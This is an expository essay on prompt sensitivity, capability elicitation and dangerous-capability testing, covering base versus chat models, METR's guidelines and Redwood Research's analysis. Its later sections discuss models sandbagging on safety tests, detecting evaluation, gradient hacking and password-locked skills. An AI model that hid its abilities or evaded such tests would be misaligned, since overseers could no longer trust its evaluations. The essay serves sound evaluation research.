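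Real differences between prompts can cause a similar problem. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 difficult science questions to GPT-4o, 100 times each. They began some prompts with "Please" and others with "I order you to". GPT-4o was 61 percentage points more accurate with "Please" on one question and 63 points less accurate with it on another. With 100 runs for each wording, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so these differences are not due to chance. Yet over the whole test, accuracy was about the same with both wordings.

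Someone who picked the better wording for each question after seeing the results could report a much higher score. But nobody would know which wording to use for a new question.

The instruction about answer format had a more consistent effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. The share that each model answered correctly in most runs hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made correct answers more consistent without increasing the number of questions the models could usually answer.

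### Medprompt and reasoning models

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, protected their results against lucky prompts. They set aside 20% of each dataset until they had finished developing Medprompt, a method for answering medical questions with GPT-4. Averaged over nine datasets, it scored 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others, so they had probably not overfitted. Medprompt works as follows:

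1. GPT-4 answers a set of training questions and writes an explanation for each. The software keeps only the explanations that led to a correct answer.
2. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their explanations.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

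On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 90.2%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary prompt with five examples. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and solved examples and voting added 2.2 points each. These figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

Writing out its reasoning lets the model do more computation before it answers. Examples similar to the question may clarify the task, but they may also supply a relevant medical fact. Comparing them with randomly chosen examples could help to show whether they do. Voting, which takes the most common of several answers, makes the model more reliable. If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of being right, at least three of five answers will be right 84% of the time.

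A year later, several of the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before it answered. With a plain prompt, it scored 96.0% on MedQA (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024, *From Medprompt to o1*). It also beat GPT-4 with Medprompt, by 98.2% to 92.7%, on a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, so memorised questions can't explain that lead.

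Five solved examples made o1-preview significantly worse on MedQA. Voting still helped on every test, as did asking it to reason for longer. Because o1-preview and GPT-4 differ in other ways too, we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from training on reasoning. But o1-preview did by default much of what Medprompt had made GPT-4 do.

Later studies suggest that general advice about how to reason has become less useful. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested five prompting techniques on 218 programming tasks. The gains were smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes negative, but examples still helped Qwen2.5-7B substantially. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) concludes that detailed rules that suit GPT-4o can hinder GPT-5. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques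 for Large Language Models* (2026) found that no technique was best on every kind of task. It also found no statistically significant differences between techniques, though real differences may still exist.

There are exceptions. *PRIME* (2026) reports that a structured prompt raised average accuracy on algorithmic tasks from 37.4% to 90.0%, and raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, from 24.3% to 83.8%. Together with the gains in *ArguAgent* and *Procedure without Judgment*, this suggests that prompts still help a lot when they specify a procedure or a standard that the model wouldn't follow otherwise. Telling a recent model to think carefully probably adds much less. The gains for leading models are harder to judge. Without the extra sentence, Claude Opus 5, one of the four frontier models in *Procedure without Judgment*, was correct on all 21 tasks that it didn't refuse.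 Those tasks were easier than average, and a better prompt could not have improved its score on them.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed test as proof that the model lacks the ability. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, argue that many tests require skills besides the one they are meant to measure. For example, a small model might give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, yet fail when asked which of the two is grammatical. To answer, it must also understand the question and connect each label to the right sentence. A larger model can do this easily, so the test exaggerates the difference in grammatical knowledge between the two models.

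The choice of prompt can put large models at a disadvantage too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that standard prompts hid the ability of larger models on 7.7% of benchmark problems. Smaller models did better on these problems with standard prompts, but larger models did better when asked for short answers. Using the same standard prompt for every model would have led to the wrong conclusion about which was more capable.

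A model may also encode a fact that it never states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared what models write with what researchers can detect in their internal activity. In some cases the activity distinguished the correct answer from wrong ones, but the model didn't write the correct answer even in many samples. Heavy sampling can therefore miss knowledge, including facts that a chat model seems to have lost. This doesn't show that the right prompt would bring out the answer, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

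This makes it hard to interpret a finding about base models in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. The study measured how well one model could convey a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, to another. The first model labelled texts, and the second tried to infer the instruction behind the labels. For 65 of 1,270 concepts, success levelled off at a low value even as models became more capable. The study then tested whether seven base models did better on these concepts than their post-trained versions.

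On average, the post-trained models scored higher than the base models on a noise-adjusted measure of agreement between labels. They led by 0.008 on the 65 difficult concepts, a difference that could be due to chance, and by about 0.035 on the others. The paper concludes that base models don't recover what their post-trained versions can't.

But only one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, passed all three of the study's checks that it could handle the task format, so the average may partly measure how well base models coped with the format. Qwen2.5-32B beat its post-trained version on all three groups of concepts, with its largest lead, 0.040, on the difficult ones. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive. The average also covers only the labelling of texts, so it is weak evidence about mathematics, chess or recalling facts.

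### Lower bounds and ceilings

Suppose a model answers 390 of 500 new questions correctly, or 78%, with a prompt chosen in advance. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the model's true accuracy with this prompt is very probably above 74%. This is a lower bound on what the model can do on such questions, and a worse score with another prompt would not reduce it. If the prompt supplied no information, the ability comes from the model.

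Nobody can establish a ceiling on a model's ability in the same way, because an untried prompt might do better. Gwern's principle rests on this point. GPT-4o, for example, played chess far better once Dynomight found a better prompt.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* nevertheless tries to estimate a ceiling. It breaks prompts into short instructions that each improve the model's performance, then uses a method that ecologists use to count animals. If repeated searches keep finding the same instructions, few are left to discover, but if many turn up only once, there are probably more. The estimated number still unseen is

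f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

where f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. If ten instructions turned up once and five turned up twice, about 7.5 are still missing. The researchers then estimate how much those would add to the score. When they tested the method on earlier stages of their own searches, its predictions were typically off by about 0.02.

This estimate is useful for deciding when to stop a search, but it is an upper limit only for the kinds of prompts the search can find. The researchers say that it leaves out changes that can't be broken into separate instructions, such as tone or persona. Continuation priming relies on such changes, so a base model given a well-written opening could exceed the estimate. The researchers' own search also beat *GEPA* and other optimisers by up to 14%, so the best prompts those methods found were not the best possible.

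Showing that a base model is better than its chat version requires a lower bound on the base model's ability that is higher than the upper bound on the chat model's. If the base model scores 78% with its best opening and the chat model scores 70% with an ordinary request, the lower bound may be secure, but there is hardly any evidence that the chat model couldn't reach 78% with a better prompt. To make the claim convincing, most of the prompting effort would have to go into the chat model.

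## Whether safety tests should include base models

Many leading AI companies have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score can justify releasing a model, so testers need an upper limit on what it can do, which a few good prompts can't establish. If post-training hides a dangerous ability, a test of the chat model may miss it. Some critics therefore want developers to test the base model too.

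### The dispute over DeepMind's tests

In 2024 Google DeepMind reported tests of its Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. It found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. One critic objected that DeepMind had tested the post-trained models and not the base models.

The critic's analogy was a chess program whose trainers reward it for making them work hard to win but punish it for beating them. The program would learn to lose, so an ordinary test would give it a low rating. But it would have to know a lot of chess to give players of every strength a close game.

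The case for testing base models depends on three claims:

1. Training on human preferences makes a model stop showing some abilities.
2. Those abilities can remain in the network.
3. A test of the base model would reveal them.

There is strong evidence that a model can have skills it doesn't show under some prompts. Password-locked models show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, and GPT-4o played much better chess after Dynomight changed only the prompt.

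The first claim is true of some tasks and false of others. One reply to the critic was that developers want their models to be good at software, mathematics and working as agents, so they train for these abilities rather than against them. A better analogy would then be a chess program trained to win. Results on computer tasks support this reply, including METR's finding that GPT-4's base version did far worse than its chat version. But developers have less reason to train models to play chess from game records, predict people's mistakes or recall obscure numbers, and chat models have done worse than base models at all three. A dangerous task can draw on both kinds of ability. Breaking into a computer is mostly software work, so the tuned version could be the better one to test. A weapons project might also need obscure facts, and the base version could be better for testing that part.

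Both sides accepted that refusals could be a problem. A chat model may refuse to help with a weapon, or make only a weak attempt, even if it could do the task. Defenders of the usual tests thought that testers would normally notice, because the model refuses openly, and that a little fine-tuning would remove this behavior. The critic asked how anyone could be sure that this was always true, and whether it would remain true as models became stronger.

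The third claim is the weakest, since a base model can fail because of the prompt or the format, and may even refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. Some of the base models' refusals may come from chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predate ChatGPT, showed a different pattern.

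In the chess analogy, training the program to lose narrowly might make it better at chess while concealing the improvement. The base version would then be weaker than the tuned one really is, so testing either version would underestimate the tuned program's ability. The critic acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

Several people in the debate preferred testing a "helpful-only" model, trained to do any task as well as possible, without safety restrictions. The critic agreed that such a model would probably score higher than the base model, perhaps much higher, but was uneasy about anyone creating one.

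The case for using base models is stronger when testers are looking for abilities that nobody has thought to test. Recognising an anonymous author is one example. A related ability could help a criminal find someone's private account from their public writing and then use it to deceive them. An open-ended session with a base model might reveal such an ability when a fixed list of tasks would not. Testers can then measure it in whichever version shows it best.

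### METR's method: fix the failures that look easy to fix

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, because someone might steal or download a model and fine-tune it, and the users of a popular model will try many prompts. Outside testers may also worry that a developer has altered a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the ability being tested.

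The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent. Give it the best scaffold available.
2. Run it on practice tasks, find out why it fails, and try to fix the main causes.
3. Run it on separate test tasks. Correct any failures that look easy to fix, and leave the rest.
4. Add a safety margin for improvements that other people might make later.

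The first step rules out relying on an untuned base model. The method also depends on sorting failures correctly. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training or a bug fix would remove it on nearly all tasks. Examples include refusals, errors in simple formatting, and submitting an answer without checking it when plenty of time is left. METR would presumably also call it spurious when base models scored zero on ContractBench because they couldn't write a proper tool call.

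A "real" failure has no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR also describes trade-offs, in which a fix for one task might worsen performance on another. For example, checking every step reduces an agent's mistakes but may use up its tokens. Testers may correct these failures during the test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and count any that remain as real.

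METR gives some signs that a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct it, and the model should err in the same direction each time. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, while one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates probably has poor judgement.

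Testers can deal with a spurious failure, such as a refusal, by fixing it and rerunning the task, by patching it and continuing, or by counting the run as a success. The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails the other 30 because of bad reasoning. If every refusal counts as a success, the score is 70%. But the model succeeded on only 40 of the 70 tasks it attempted. If it would do equally well on the refused tasks, rerunning them without refusals would add about 17 successes, for a score of 57%. Counting every refusal as a success is cautious, which may be appropriate for a safety test, but it doesn't estimate ability.

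METR released the guidelines in a collection labelled version 0.1. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them and called its recommendations informed guesses. It hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It warned that testers could underestimate a model by mistaking a fixable failure for a real one, or overestimate it by making the opposite mistake.

A later test of OpenAI's o1 showed how much time this can take. METR had about ten days with the model, and small changes to the scaffold produced large improvements. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when the time ran out, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do.

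The size of the safety margin is also uncertain. METR offered its measurements of GPT-4 as a guide, in which OpenAI's post-training had raised the score far more than METR's own improvements. A tester who expects others to make only modest improvements would add a much smaller margin than one who expects them to repeat a whole post-training team's work. METR thought that people with access to a model's parameters could probably improve it more than METR had.

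### When prompting or training gives an upper limit

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions that must hold for a test score to show the upper limit of what a model will do in use. It separates what people might get a model to do from what the model might do by itself.

Testers can set an upper limit on what people could do with a model only if they are at least as capable as those people. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. But it is less capable than all the researchers who publish work on fine-tuning, so developers need to repeat the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests works only while the model stays on secure servers, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

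To limit what the model might do by itself, testers have to rule out underperformance. If they only prompt a helpful-only model, they need to show three things:

1. They have listed the plausible reasons why the model might underperform. These include reluctance to do harm, imitation of less capable humans, and sandbagging.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them. Reluctance to do harm should appear in many training tasks, so training can correct it.
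3. Those that remain are unlikely. A model might sandbag only on the most important safety tests, and general training would hardly affect that.

A base model doesn't meet the second condition because it has had no helpful-only training, so a low score from a prompted base model doesn't establish an upper limit on its ability.

Fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself is a stronger test. Evan Hubinger argues in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that a model could hardly hide a skill while developers trained it on that skill, because it would probably need to interfere with its own training, which is called "gradient hacking". Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures. Fine-tuning gives an upper limit on a model's ability only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and the training both penalises and removes that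 underperformance.

Each condition can fail. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and randomly choose five for training and five for the test. If the model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. If it is, training never penalises the sandbagging, and the testers may mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

Training on human examples may also teach a worse method than the model's own. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that copied the humans might do worse as a result. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it can only reward what the model tries. A model that deliberately avoids a promising strategy will never get a reward for it. (Testers could respond by suggesting strategies and checking whether the model follows them properly.)

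Experiments with password-locked models can't fully settle whether training recovers hidden skill, because they only test recovery up to a level researchers have already observed.

### Giving every model the same training

Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because one model may score higher only as a result of more practice for the test during training. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned every model on a benchmark's training examples before scoring it. They gave each model a fixed amount of preparation instead of searching for a good prompt.

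They tested 61 base and chat models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. The models trained on up to 50,000 examples for each benchmark, with three different learning rates, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then measured how far any two benchmarks agreed about which models were better:

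Kendall's τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Without the training, Kendall's τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order (ignoring ties). With it, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The rankings are also relevant to the difference between base and chat models. The table shows some of the positions the paper plots for question answering, where 1 is best.

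| Model | Base, before training | Chat, before training | Base, after training | Chat, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 39 | 10 | 11 |

Before the extra training, a tester could have concluded that post-training had badly damaged Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Afterwards, each model's base and chat versions ranked next to each other. Most of the difference therefore came from something a little task training could change, such as the form of the answers. The base versions still ranked slightly ahead, but the researchers had moved models up or down within the margin of error to make the plots clearer, so a gap of one place means little.

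Zhang and colleagues also compared models without prompting them, by measuring how well each predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv that it couldn't have seen in pretraining. The ranking on this measure agreed well with the rankings after task training among base models (τ = 0.78), but much less well among chat models (0.51). So how well a base model predicts text is a fairly good sign of how it will compare with other base models after task training, although it doesn't show whether the model can do any particular dangerous task.

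The same method would be hard to use for safety tests. The study included only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and few dangerous tasks are likely to have that many good solutions. Collecting them could also be dangerous. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. A high score after training on thousands of examples may also partly reflect what the model learned from them.

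### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer has to test a version of the model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and the released version to learn whether the safeguards work. If the version without safeguards can't help with a weapon, it matters little whether the released version refuses. If it can help and the released version refuses, safety depends on how hard the refusals are to get around. Refusals offer little protection when anyone can download the model, because a few training examples can remove them.

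For most dangerous tasks, a helpful-only model seems a better choice than the base model for testing without safeguards, because it can follow instructions and use tools. The base model is a useful addition when a task depends on recalling facts or continuing a specialised kind of document, provided that testers put effort into the prompt.

Testers have not always put in that work. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review of developers' reports from the time of Gemini 1.5, called their efforts to bring out the models' abilities "quite basic". A more recent article from Redwood Research says developers' assessments of whether their models are aligned are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. It calls tests of covert capabilities weak because models probably detect when they are being tested, may not be showing their full ability, and might sandbag without anyone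 noticing.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treated targeted sandbagging as beyond the models of its time, so prompting a helpful-only model would have been enough. If models can now sandbag this way, testers also need to train them on the dangerous tasks. A base model that does much better than its tuned version on such a task would be a useful warning. Equally poor scores would not rule out sandbagging, since the base model may have failed because of the prompt.
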